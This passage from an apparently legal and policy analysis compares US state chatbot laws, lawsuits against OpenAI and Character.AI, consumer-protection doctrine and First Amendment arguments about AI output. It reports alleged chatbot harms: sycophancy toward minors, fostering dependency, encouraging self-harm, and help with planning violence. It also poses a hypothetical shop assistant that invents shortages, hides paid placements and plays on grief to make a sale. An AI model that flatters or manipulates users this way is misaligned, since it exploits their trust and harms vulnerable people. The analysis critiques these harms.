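New York and California differ most in how they treat an occasional failure. According to Brinsa, California generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, so a company can point to its testing if one bad message gets through. New York gives it no comparable defence. If a chatbot has a million conversations with minors in a day and flatters the child in one of every thousand, a Californian auditor might consider that a good record, while in New York it could mean a thousand violations. But a company with a mediocre product can pass an audit if its paperwork is thorough. That is harder under New York's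 rule, because the attorney general can look directly at what the chatbot told children.

Other states have mostly passed less restrictive laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by the beginning of September, before California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and tactics that prolong use, such as points or rewards. Many also require tools for parents.

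Beyond that, the laws differ. Most of the duties towards minors apply when the provider knows or has reason to know a user's age, but Colorado requires providers to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate it, and Georgia requires this in some circumstances. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Washington goes furthest on disclosure by requiring providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to users of any age.

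States can also draw on a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children. Shared wording would make compliance simpler, but only if legislatures adopted the bill without amending it.

### The dispute over wording and useful tools

Critics of the New York law complain most about its undefined terms. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In an example from her organisation that Brinsa relays, a child confides in a chatbot and gets the reply "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The attorney general might regard those words as harmless support or as illegal flattery. The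 organisation also points out that one unexpected message might create liability, because the law applies "at any point" in an interaction.

Better drafting could solve part of this problem. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a children's chatbot bill gives a definition of "sycophantic" that refers to validating a user's preferences or desires. New York's law defines neither "flattery" nor "sycophancy". The state's attorney general can issue rules to clarify them, but companies have only two months between the law's signing and its effective date.

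The loss of useful tools is a more serious objection, and the Future of Privacy Forum gives a good example. A child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and on Tuesday asks about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The memory rule may prevent the chatbot from using what the child said on Monday to warn them. An operator might avoid this problem by letting a parent record the allergy, since the rule covers only information "acquired from the user". That seems a clumsy way to make a safe product lawful, and it wouldn't help a child whose parents never opened the settings.

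The memory rule could also work against suicide prevention. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, as Tobey and colleagues describe. A New York chatbot may respond to what a teenager says tonight but be unable to connect it with what he said last week. If so, the rule removes a protection that other states require.

The trade association CCIA (2026) warned legislators in June that the bill would effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring, creative writing tools and special education products that use emotional engagement to motivate children. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, also worries that the bill threatens homework help and coding assistants, and raises constitutional free speech concerns. CCIA's prediction looks exaggerated. A tutor can still adapt to a pupil's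 algebra mistakes, which are hardly "matters personal to the user" in the way her parents' divorce is. Creative writing tools are at greater risk because the law covers fictional characters as well as real people.

CCIA also thinks the ban on encouraging isolation could stop a chatbot from giving basic public health warnings. A court would be unlikely to punish advice to stay at home with measles, but a cautious company might still block it. CCIA's other suggestion is to protect only children under 13, the age cutoff in federal children's privacy law. That would make the rules easier to reconcile with teenagers' use of chatbots for schoolwork, but it would exclude most of the people the law is meant to help, including anyone the age of Adam Raine, the Californian whose death at 16 prompted Adam's Law.

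### Age checks and the patchwork

Restrictions on companion chatbots for minors may require adults to prove their age before a chatbot can remember details such as their health problems. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to rules that make adults give up privacy to protect children. It has proposed that parents instead set a "child flag" on a device, which apps would have to respect. This would spare most adults from age checks, but it relies on parents to set the flag, and the children who most need protection may be the ones whose parents don't.

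New York's safeguards partly address this objection, because the company must delete the data immediately. But the law lets a company choose between offering an anonymous method and offering one that doesn't require identity documents, so it guarantees neither. A company could comply by offering a passport check and a face scan, which some adults would dislike just as much. Others would accept the restricted chatbot to avoid both, so a law meant for children would in effect limit what those adults receive.

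The last complaint is that there are too many different rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". A large company can handle much of this by following the strictest rule everywhere, but it would still need an audit for California, and it would be applying New York's memory limits to children in Oregon. Smaller companies may leave some states or never enter them. Still, legislators disagree about what works, and comparing the results of different state laws may help show who is right.

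### The sponsors' replies

The bill's sponsors mostly answered these objections by pointing to the danger. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Assemblymember Alex Bores argues that the state must regulate chatbot developers to prevent deaths like that of Raine, whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. His co-sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, told LaCasse that companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers". The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

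This is a strong reason to have a law, but it doesn't explain why the law needs a 12-hour limit on remembering allergies. The amendments are a better reply, because they addressed some of the criticism. Between January and the final vote, legislators added the exemption for research and technical tools, dropped the ban on "I" and removed private lawsuits.

Opponents also asked New York to wait to see how its 2025 companion law worked. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* noted that the law had been in effect for less than six months. The sponsors have a much stronger case on this point. Tobey and colleagues found that, of twelve states' companion laws, only New York's and Rhode Island's gave minors no additional protection. Waiting would have produced evidence about disclosures and crisis protocols, but very little about flattery or simulated friendship.

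### The evidence on minors

Gonzalez developed the bill with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors* (2026) presents the evidence that supporters recommended to legislative staff, which is mainly a survey of teenagers, product tests that the nonprofit conducted with Stanford researchers, and lawsuits.

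*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports a survey in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. It also cites a RAND study from June in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had asked chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. These figures do not measure harm. Some of these young people may have received good advice that they would not have sought from anyone else, and the RAND sample includes adults.

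Product tests are better evidence that something is wrong with a chatbot than of how it affects children. If testers can get one to encourage self-harm, the company has a defect to fix, whatever the average user experiences. Such tests can't show how often children receive these answers in ordinary use, or what the children do after receiving them.

The lawsuits describe actual injuries, but their claims are allegations, and people who sue are not a representative sample of users. The fact sheet lists seven cases against OpenAI under the heading "AI Delusional Disorder", but only one, the Lacey case, concerns a minor. The other six raise concerns about chatbots in general and support a law covering all users at least as well as one covering only minors.

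Legislators don't need a controlled trial before they forbid chatbots to encourage suicide, because nothing of value is lost if the ban proves unnecessary. The memory limit needs more evidence because it takes away something that children may benefit from. Ideally, that evidence would compare young people whose chatbots remember personal details with similar young people whose chatbots do not. Nothing on the supporters' list appears to make that comparison.

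## The case for general duties enforced in court

New York's legislators had to decide in advance which chatbot features harm children, and they had little evidence about some of them, such as memory. Supporters of general duties would rather let companies build what they like, then have courts hold them liable, under rules that apply to every seller, if a product misleads or injures someone. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says, "No law has an AI exemption." EPIC also helped write the model bill on minors' chatbots, so it evidently wants special rules as well. But the technology companies that oppose the EU's Digital Fairness Act treat existing law as a reason not to add any.

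A list of forbidden outputs has to name each tactic, and a model trained on sales data may find one that no legislator thought of. A duty not to deceive customers covers that tactic even if no one has listed it. General duties would also be better for a child with a peanut allergy, because a chatbot could remember the allergy unless someone showed that remembering it did harm.

### Deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces it. Every state has a similar statute, which its attorney general can enforce. Many of these statutes also let consumers sue, which Section 5 does not.

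Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, deception requires a claim, omission or other practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers what a reasonable member of that group would think. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC need not prove that anyone lost money. It also need not prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone, which makes the test easier to apply to chatbots that learn to mislead during training.

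Under US law, the invented shortage at the bookshop with the Roman history is plainly deceptive, because the claim is false and customers buy sooner when they believe it. The hidden payment very likely is too, since the FTC has long held that advertising disguised as independent advice is misleading. The selective praise is harder to call deceptive, because everything the assistant said was true and the case depends on its failure to mention the Latin. But the customer asked for a book to start with, so the recommendation implied that a beginner could read it. If she had asked only for a good book on Rome, that implication would be much weaker.

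### Unfairness and the gap it leaves

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. Since 1994, the FTC Act has required the agency to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC explained that it mostly used this power against sellers who create or exploit obstacles to consumers' free decisions, which is close to a definition of manipulation. The FTC also accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, but said that emotional harm alone ordinarily is not.

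Some states have a looser test than the federal one. In Florida, a practice that conflicts with public policy can be unfair if it is unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, or if it substantially harms consumers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on both tests. The looser test could cover process harm, because a method can be unscrupulous even if people lose little from it. But it also gives honest companies very little idea of which practices are allowed.

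Now suppose the bookshop's assistant does label the Roman history "sponsored" and mention the Latin. The customer says that her late father taught classics, and the assistant replies that reading this book would be a lovely way to feel close to him. She buys it and stops reading on page ten.

The assistant told the customer nothing false and hid nothing, so a deception claim would probably fail. An unfairness claim would be hard to win because she lost only $30 and could have said no. The FTC could add up the losses of 200,000 customers, but each had a different conversation, and some are glad they bought the book. General law therefore leaves a gap for speech that is true but manipulative and costs each person a little.

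The condition that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury is the hardest to apply. A customer can nearly always avoid a sale by declining it, but manipulation works by making her less likely to decline. If courts consider an injury avoidable whenever she could have clicked "no", unfairness will cover very little of what a chatbot says. If they instead ask whether her judgement was working properly when she agreed, they will have to settle some of the questions on which Susser, Noggle and Sunstein disagree.

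### Negligence and defective design

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the company owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused her a foreseeable injury of a kind the law compensates. American courts are generally reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the bookshop's customer would recover nothing. The claim is useful mainly to people who have suffered physical or psychiatric injury.

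A general duty enforced in court can also protect people who never used the product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a private suit that alleges ChatGPT worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence. The plaintiff claims negligence, defective design, failure to warn and a violation of California's unfair competition law.

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Some ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and usually look for evidence of a reasonable alternative design. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning.

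Florida invokes all of these. It argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, and that OpenAI could have built one without the harmful features. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users too much. This may help Florida's argument on sycophancy because it suggests that a less sycophantic design was available, though it does not prove that the restored version was safe enough.

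These claims depend on whether a chatbot is a "product," which is why The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls them the most consequential part of the case. Strict liability has traditionally covered objects, not ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to apply it to the publisher of a mushroom guide, although readers who relied on the book had become gravely ill.

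A federal judge in Florida took a different view of a chatbot app in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but sycophancy is harder to classify because the company produces it through training and users encounter it only as words. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction.

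European Union legislation addresses part of this problem. The new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for money wasted on an unsuitable book.

### What the states allege

Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit against a chatbot company in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Kentucky accuses Character.AI of using a human-like design that draws minors into emotional attachment, and of misleading parents about safety.

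Florida followed on 1 June with a suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the ten counts are under the state's consumer protection law. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, an order to stop the unlawful practices, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

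Part of the complaint is about manipulation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT "feigns human compassion" to collect minors' data, and that OpenAI built in features that promote compulsive use. He also argues that first-person pronouns and emotive language deceive users by suggesting the chatbot has human characteristics. New York's legislators dropped a ban on "I" and "me" from their bill, so on this point a general law against deception could be stricter than a statute written for chatbots. Florida's argument seems weak for adults, who mostly know what ChatGPT is, and stronger for an eight-year-old.

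Much of the rest concerns bad tax advice, invented legal citations and help with violence. Florida alleges, for example, that before a student shot people on the Florida State University campus, ChatGPT told him when the student union was busiest. If true, that is a grave safety failure, but the chatbot was not manipulating him. A verdict for Florida on such facts would do little to settle whether a company may use flattery to keep people talking.

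A separate investigation is more relevant to commercial manipulation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 12 June it was cooperating with a coalition of state attorneys general. The coalition, reportedly of 42 states, had subpoenaed the company for information on subjects including advertising, engagement and sycophancy. Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain evidence that outsiders lack, such as internal tests of how a change in tone affects the time people spend, although a subpoena is not an accusation.

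Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe without any basis. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to raise engagement and build dependency. They further accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

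Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes a count in Arizona's case against OpenAI that treats sycophancy and human-like design as dark patterns. Arizona accuses OpenAI of deceiving users by hiding that it used these features to foster dependency. This theory treats manipulation as a failure to disclose, which courts know how to handle, and Arizona would not have to show that any particular compliment was false. The weakness is that OpenAI might cure the violation by telling users that its chatbot tends to agree with them, without changing how the chatbot behaves.

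Some of the October claims rest on specific statutes rather than general duties. Montana relies partly on a privacy statute that forbids companies from using design features to significantly extend a minor's time on a service without consent. Arkansas adds a children's privacy law to its claims of negligence, nuisance and defective design. State lawyers evidently do not think the general tests make specific statutes unnecessary.

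Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October, accusing them of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging deceptive safety statements and public nuisance, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

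### OpenAI's reply and where the cases stand

OpenAI answers that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers, including safeguards against content about self-harm and reminders to take breaks. It adds that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But those teenagers could still include a small group who talk to it for hours every night, and the lawsuits are about that group. OpenAI also says it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", which is a better point because a judgment against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

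So far, the parties have mostly fought over procedure. OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, but a federal judge had sent it back to state court by mid-September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had prepared for this by expressly disclaiming any federal claim. It uses the federal children's privacy law only as evidence that OpenAI's conduct is unfair under Florida law.

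Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that on 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. As of early December, no court appears to have granted that request or decided any of the state suits against OpenAI on the merits.

### What the FTC won from Amazon

The FTC's case against Amazon, which did not involve a chatbot, is the best evidence that American consumer law can deal with dark patterns. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime, its paid subscription, without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon employees had called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

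In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of this, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon also had to make cancellation easy and replace wording such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping" with a clear button for declining Prime.

The refunds average about $43 per customer, not much more than the price of the Roman history. So American law can deal with small losses when enough people suffer them. But Amazon's customers had all gone through much the same screens, which the FTC could show to a judge, whereas a chatbot may pressure each customer in different words.

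The FTC also relied on a specific statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires companies that sell subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly, obtain express consent and provide a simple way to cancel. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had violated this Act by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Section 5 alone does not let the FTC collect civil penalties for a first violation, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it much harder for the agency to win refunds. Without the 2010 Act, Amazon might have paid far less. The settlement is therefore better evidence for a general duty backed by a narrow rule than for a general duty on its own.

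### A duty of loyalty

Some scholars would add another general duty to cover speech that is true but manipulative. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, the law professor Jack Balkin (2016) compares online companies to doctors and lawyers because people tell all of them private things, depend on their expertise and cannot easily check their work. He argues that the law should treat some of these companies as fiduciaries, who must act in the interest of the people who trust them. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2021) would forbid companies to use people's data or design technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trusted them.

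The idea was about data and predates ChatGPT, but it suits AI assistants even better, because people ask them directly for advice. The duty would bar an assistant from serving its maker's interests against its user's. If a general assistant recommended the Roman history to a beginner because the publisher had paid, it would breach the duty even if all the praise was true. The remark about her father would also be disloyal if the assistant made it to earn the commission.

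A duty of loyalty also makes small losses easier to handle. An agent who takes a secret commission traditionally has to hand it over even if the client lost nothing. A court could likewise make the assistant's maker give up the publisher's payment, without asking whether the customer enjoyed the book. Loyalty comes closest of all the general duties to addressing process harm.

The duty applies less obviously to the bookshop's own assistant. Customers don't expect a shop to send them to a cheaper rival, and a salesperson is not normally a fiduciary. The duty fits best where a company invites people to rely on its product as their own adviser. Courts would have to decide how far it applies to a shop whose assistant says it is there to find the right book for each customer.

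Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) criticize the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They point out that directors of an ordinary American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company earns more when users stay longer than is good for them, its directors cannot be loyal to both users and shareholders. A doctor may also be tempted to act against her patients' interests, but her practice does not usually depend on doing so.

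Balkin (2020) replies in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* that directors may pursue profit only within the law. A duty to users would limit how a company makes money, much as pollution law does, and shareholders could not fault directors for obeying it. Investment advisers with shareholders of their own already owe their clients a federal duty of loyalty, which supports his argument. The conflict between duties to users and to shareholders is also milder at OpenAI, whose main for-profit entity is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects.

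Balkin's argument about shareholders is stronger, but Khan and Pozen also doubt that the duty would change much. A strict duty may forbid business models that depend on engagement, while one loose enough to permit them may stop only flagrant betrayals. The duty looks workable for paid recommendations, because the conflict of interest comes from the payment, which a court can take away. It is much vaguer for engagement, because a long conversation with a companion chatbot may serve a lonely person's interests that day but damage them by the end of the year. The Data Care Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but it has not become law.

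### Waiting for harm

An advantage of general duties is that someone must present evidence before a court restricts a product, so a company does not lose a useful feature just because a legislator imagined a way to misuse it. Litigation can also produce evidence, since each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath.

Waiting is far more tolerable when someone loses $30 on a book than when a teenager dies. But private lawsuits are least likely where waiting is most acceptable, because families sue over deaths and hardly anyone hires a lawyer over $30. For small harms, the approach therefore depends on public agencies with the budget and the will to pursue many losses together.

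Court cases also move more slowly than the products change. The Amazon case took 27 months from complaint to settlement. Florida and OpenAI spent much of the first summer of their case disputing which court should hear it. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and its new flagship, GPT-5.5, in April. A jury may end up ruling on flattery by a model that is no longer in use. The ruling could still deter companies from releasing another model with the same fault, but only if it explains what was wrong.

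Settlements rarely provide that explanation. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. As Levy notes, the safety measures bound only Meta, which promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. Other companies can read Meta's promises but cannot tell which ones the law required. Some may copy all of them to be safe, and others may take the risk of waiting until they are sued.

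General duties also don't necessarily keep the government's role small. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the eight states want injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. Florida is using a consumer protection law that does not mention AI to ask a single judge to stop a company from developing new models, whereas New York's legislators at least debated and amended their statute before voting on it.

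## The case for keeping government out of AI speech

Some American libertarians and free speech campaigners are more alarmed by the power Florida wants to give a judge than by a chatbot that flatters people to sell them things. They argue that government power over AI answers is more dangerous than company power, even if companies sometimes treat users badly, because it is easier to stop using a manipulative product than to leave the state.

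### Leaving a product and leaving the state

Somebody has to decide how a chatbot answers, and when a company does, users who dislike the result can go elsewhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects this to be easier with AI than with social media. People who leave a social network lose their audience there, but changing chatbots takes little more than a new account. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings because of choices Google had made about diversity. Users who objected could switch to a competitor the same day, and Google soon changed the product.

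A law applies to every competitor at once, so if a legislature forbids chatbots to discuss a subject, a dissatisfied user has no other chatbot to try. She can vote for someone else or emigrate, but both take far longer than switching to another chatbot. The government can also fine and imprison people, and it has a strong interest in what citizens think of it, while a private seller such as a bookshop only wants to make a sale.

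Government power over chatbots' answers also passes to whoever wins the next election, as Corbin Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, written for the technology think tank TechFreedom. He asks conservatives to imagine a government that makes Gemini's pictures compulsory, and progressives to imagine Donald Trump deciding what chatbots may discuss. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) grants that chatbots can be infuriating but still prefers protected AI speech to answers the government determines.

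Officials can also stretch a consumer law to cover politics. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free-expression advocacy group FIRE, describes a July 2025 letter in which Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI for "consumer misrepresentation" because ChatGPT had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE considers the letter jawboning, which is government pressure on a private company to change speech that the government could not lawfully restrict directly. The episode is awkward for supporters of general duties, because they rely on the same kind of law.

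Regulation may make it harder for users to leave a bad product. Cato warns that large companies can afford the licences and audits that keep new competitors out, so a law meant to protect users may give them fewer alternatives.

These groups object to laws that control what chatbots tell people, but they accept some laws. The Cato Institute lists enforcement of existing law among its remedies. Barthold would let states regulate AI companies' data practices and cybersecurity, and forbid chatbots from claiming professional licences they don't have.

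The argument is much stronger for politics than for shopping. A government that can punish a chatbot for how it ranks presidents has a power worth abusing, because it can use it to influence public opinion. A rule against inventing shortages gives it very little of that influence. The freedom to leave also helps only users who realise they should leave, and the bookshop's customer may not. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely man feel guilty about logging off interferes with the decision that is supposed to protect him.

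### The right to receive information

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". It restrains only governments, so OpenAI may train ChatGPT to avoid a subject even where a legislature could not order it to. Barthold begins with users' right to receive information, a doctrine under which the government generally may not keep ideas from people who want them.

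In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee requested it by returning a card. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), it struck down a state law barring registered sex offenders from social media. Barthold reasons that if people have a right to receive Chinese propaganda, they surely have a right to receive a chatbot's answers. He concedes that *Stanley* also relied on the privacy of the home and that the facts of *Packingham* were unusual.

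Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer a possible objection, that users might remain free to read whatever chatbots produce after regulation. The Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that held booksellers responsible for obscene books whether or not they knew the contents. A seller who had to vouch for every book would stock fewer of them, and customers would lose lawful books too. An AI company that faces a penalty for one stray compliment may likewise block many harmless answers. This is a good argument against New York's rule on flattery, which contains no defence of reasonable care, but a much weaker one against penalising a company for something it ordered its assistant to do.

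None of this requires a chatbot to have rights of its own. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) cites a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court refused to consider the free speech rights of Blackie, a talking cat. Barthold can accept that result because he relies on the listener's rights. But Atkinson and colleagues think a listener's right depends on someone having spoken. A language model predicts likely words and does not intend to communicate anything, so in their view its output is not speech, and users have little or no constitutional right to receive it. They add that no binding American precedent protects anything created without a human's significant, intentional involvement.

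If users had no right to receive AI output, a state could forbid chatbots to explain the governor's voting record, and users would have no free speech objection of their own. Peter Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, avoids that result in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He agrees that the output is nobody's protected speech, but compares it to the words of foreigners abroad, who have no First Amendment rights although Americans have a protected interest in hearing them. He thinks that interest deserves real protection, though less than speech itself, so a state could regulate AI output more freely than a newspaper, but still within limits.

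The law professor Helen Norton also starts from the listener but is more favorable to regulation. Cheong's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* quotes her definition of manipulation as covertly influencing listeners' decisions to the speaker's advantage, without the listeners' conscious awareness. Norton argues that manipulation does a different kind of harm from coercion or deception, and that the government's interest in preventing it is strong enough to justify suitably tailored laws. She thinks courts could plausibly treat manipulative interfaces as conduct, but she assumes for her argument that they are speech.

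Norton's argument shows a weakness in the analogy with *Lamont*. Corliss Lamont knew that his magazine came from Beijing and wanted to read it for himself. The bookshop's customer wants advice and doesn't know that a publisher has paid for it. If the Constitution protects listeners so that they can make up their own minds, that purpose gives her little reason to want the payment hidden. Norton's definition, like others that require hidden influence, offers less protection to the lonely man whose companion chatbot pleads with him openly.

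### The right to editorial control

Barthold's second doctrine, the right to editorial control, protects the company's freedom to choose, arrange and present material, including material other people wrote. Alec Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, describes the classic case, *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court heard arguments that a few owners dominated the press and could manipulate public opinion, but it still refused to let the state overrule editors. In *Hurley* (1995), it extended similar protection to the organisers of a Boston parade, who had let many groups march without editing their messages.

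*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. A majority of the justices wrote that a company's curation of a feed is protected expression. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. As Barthold acknowledges, the passage on feeds was therefore not strictly necessary to the result, though the majority plainly wrote it to guide other judges.

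He argues that an AI company is an editor too, since it selects the training data, sets the aims of training and decides what the model should refuse. People blamed Google for Gemini's pictures because they recognised that the pictures resulted from Google's choices. He also rejects the idea that a chatbot is merely a product, like a toaster, since a book is also a product and can upset or mislead someone without being defective.

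Salib objects that developers neither write the rules that generate each answer nor know in advance what the answer will be. They want a model that can talk about almost anything, and it will produce opinions they have never considered and would reject. He compares them to parents, who aren't expressing themselves when their child speaks. Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, and that no librarian knows every view on the shelves. These comparisons only partly support his reply. Pollock could look at the finished canvas before he showed it to anyone, but nobody at the company reads the chatbot's reply before the customer does. Library books also differ from chatbot replies because they all had human authors.

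In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Peters, writing about social media feeds, thinks a company that delegates editing to AI gives up control over the decision, and that editing designed to manipulate people undermines the values that editorial rights exist to serve. Barthold thinks judges should not try to measure how much human choice went into something. The First Amendment protects a newspaper article even if the editor ran it as a favour to a friend or to attract readers.

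Atkinson and colleagues accept that output is more likely to count as speech when a developer directs the model towards a particular result. If the shop's system prompt ordered the assistant to praise the Roman history, that praise would more clearly be the shop's own speech than flattery the model learned in training. Oddly, deliberate manipulation would then seem to have a better claim to protection than accidental manipulation. In practice, the shop would gain little, because deliberate praise of its own stock is advertising, which has less protection than other speech.

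### What the court decided in Garcia

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, gave a court the chance to choose between these theories. Judge Anne Conway considered the question on a motion to dismiss, when a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, relying heavily on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. FIRE filed a brief urging the court to recognise that the First Amendment protects AI output.

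Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. She drew on Barrett's question in *Moody* and looked for a human's expressive choice behind the words. She did not rule that AI output is unprotected, and the company could have raised the point again with more evidence.

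*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) notes that the case settled before any final ruling on the merits. The order remains one trial judge's preliminary view and does not bind other courts. Another case may go further. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

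### Strict scrutiny and the exception for advertising

If AI output counts as speech, courts must then decide how closely to examine laws that restrict it. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Courts usually give such laws strict scrutiny because a government that can restrict particular messages may choose the ones it dislikes. Under strict scrutiny, the government must have a compelling interest and use the means that restrict speech least, and few laws survive this test.

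Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. Atkinson and colleagues explain that the government needs an important interest and a rule substantially related to it, and must show that the harm is real and the rule will reduce it. Salib would apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard to most rules on AI output.

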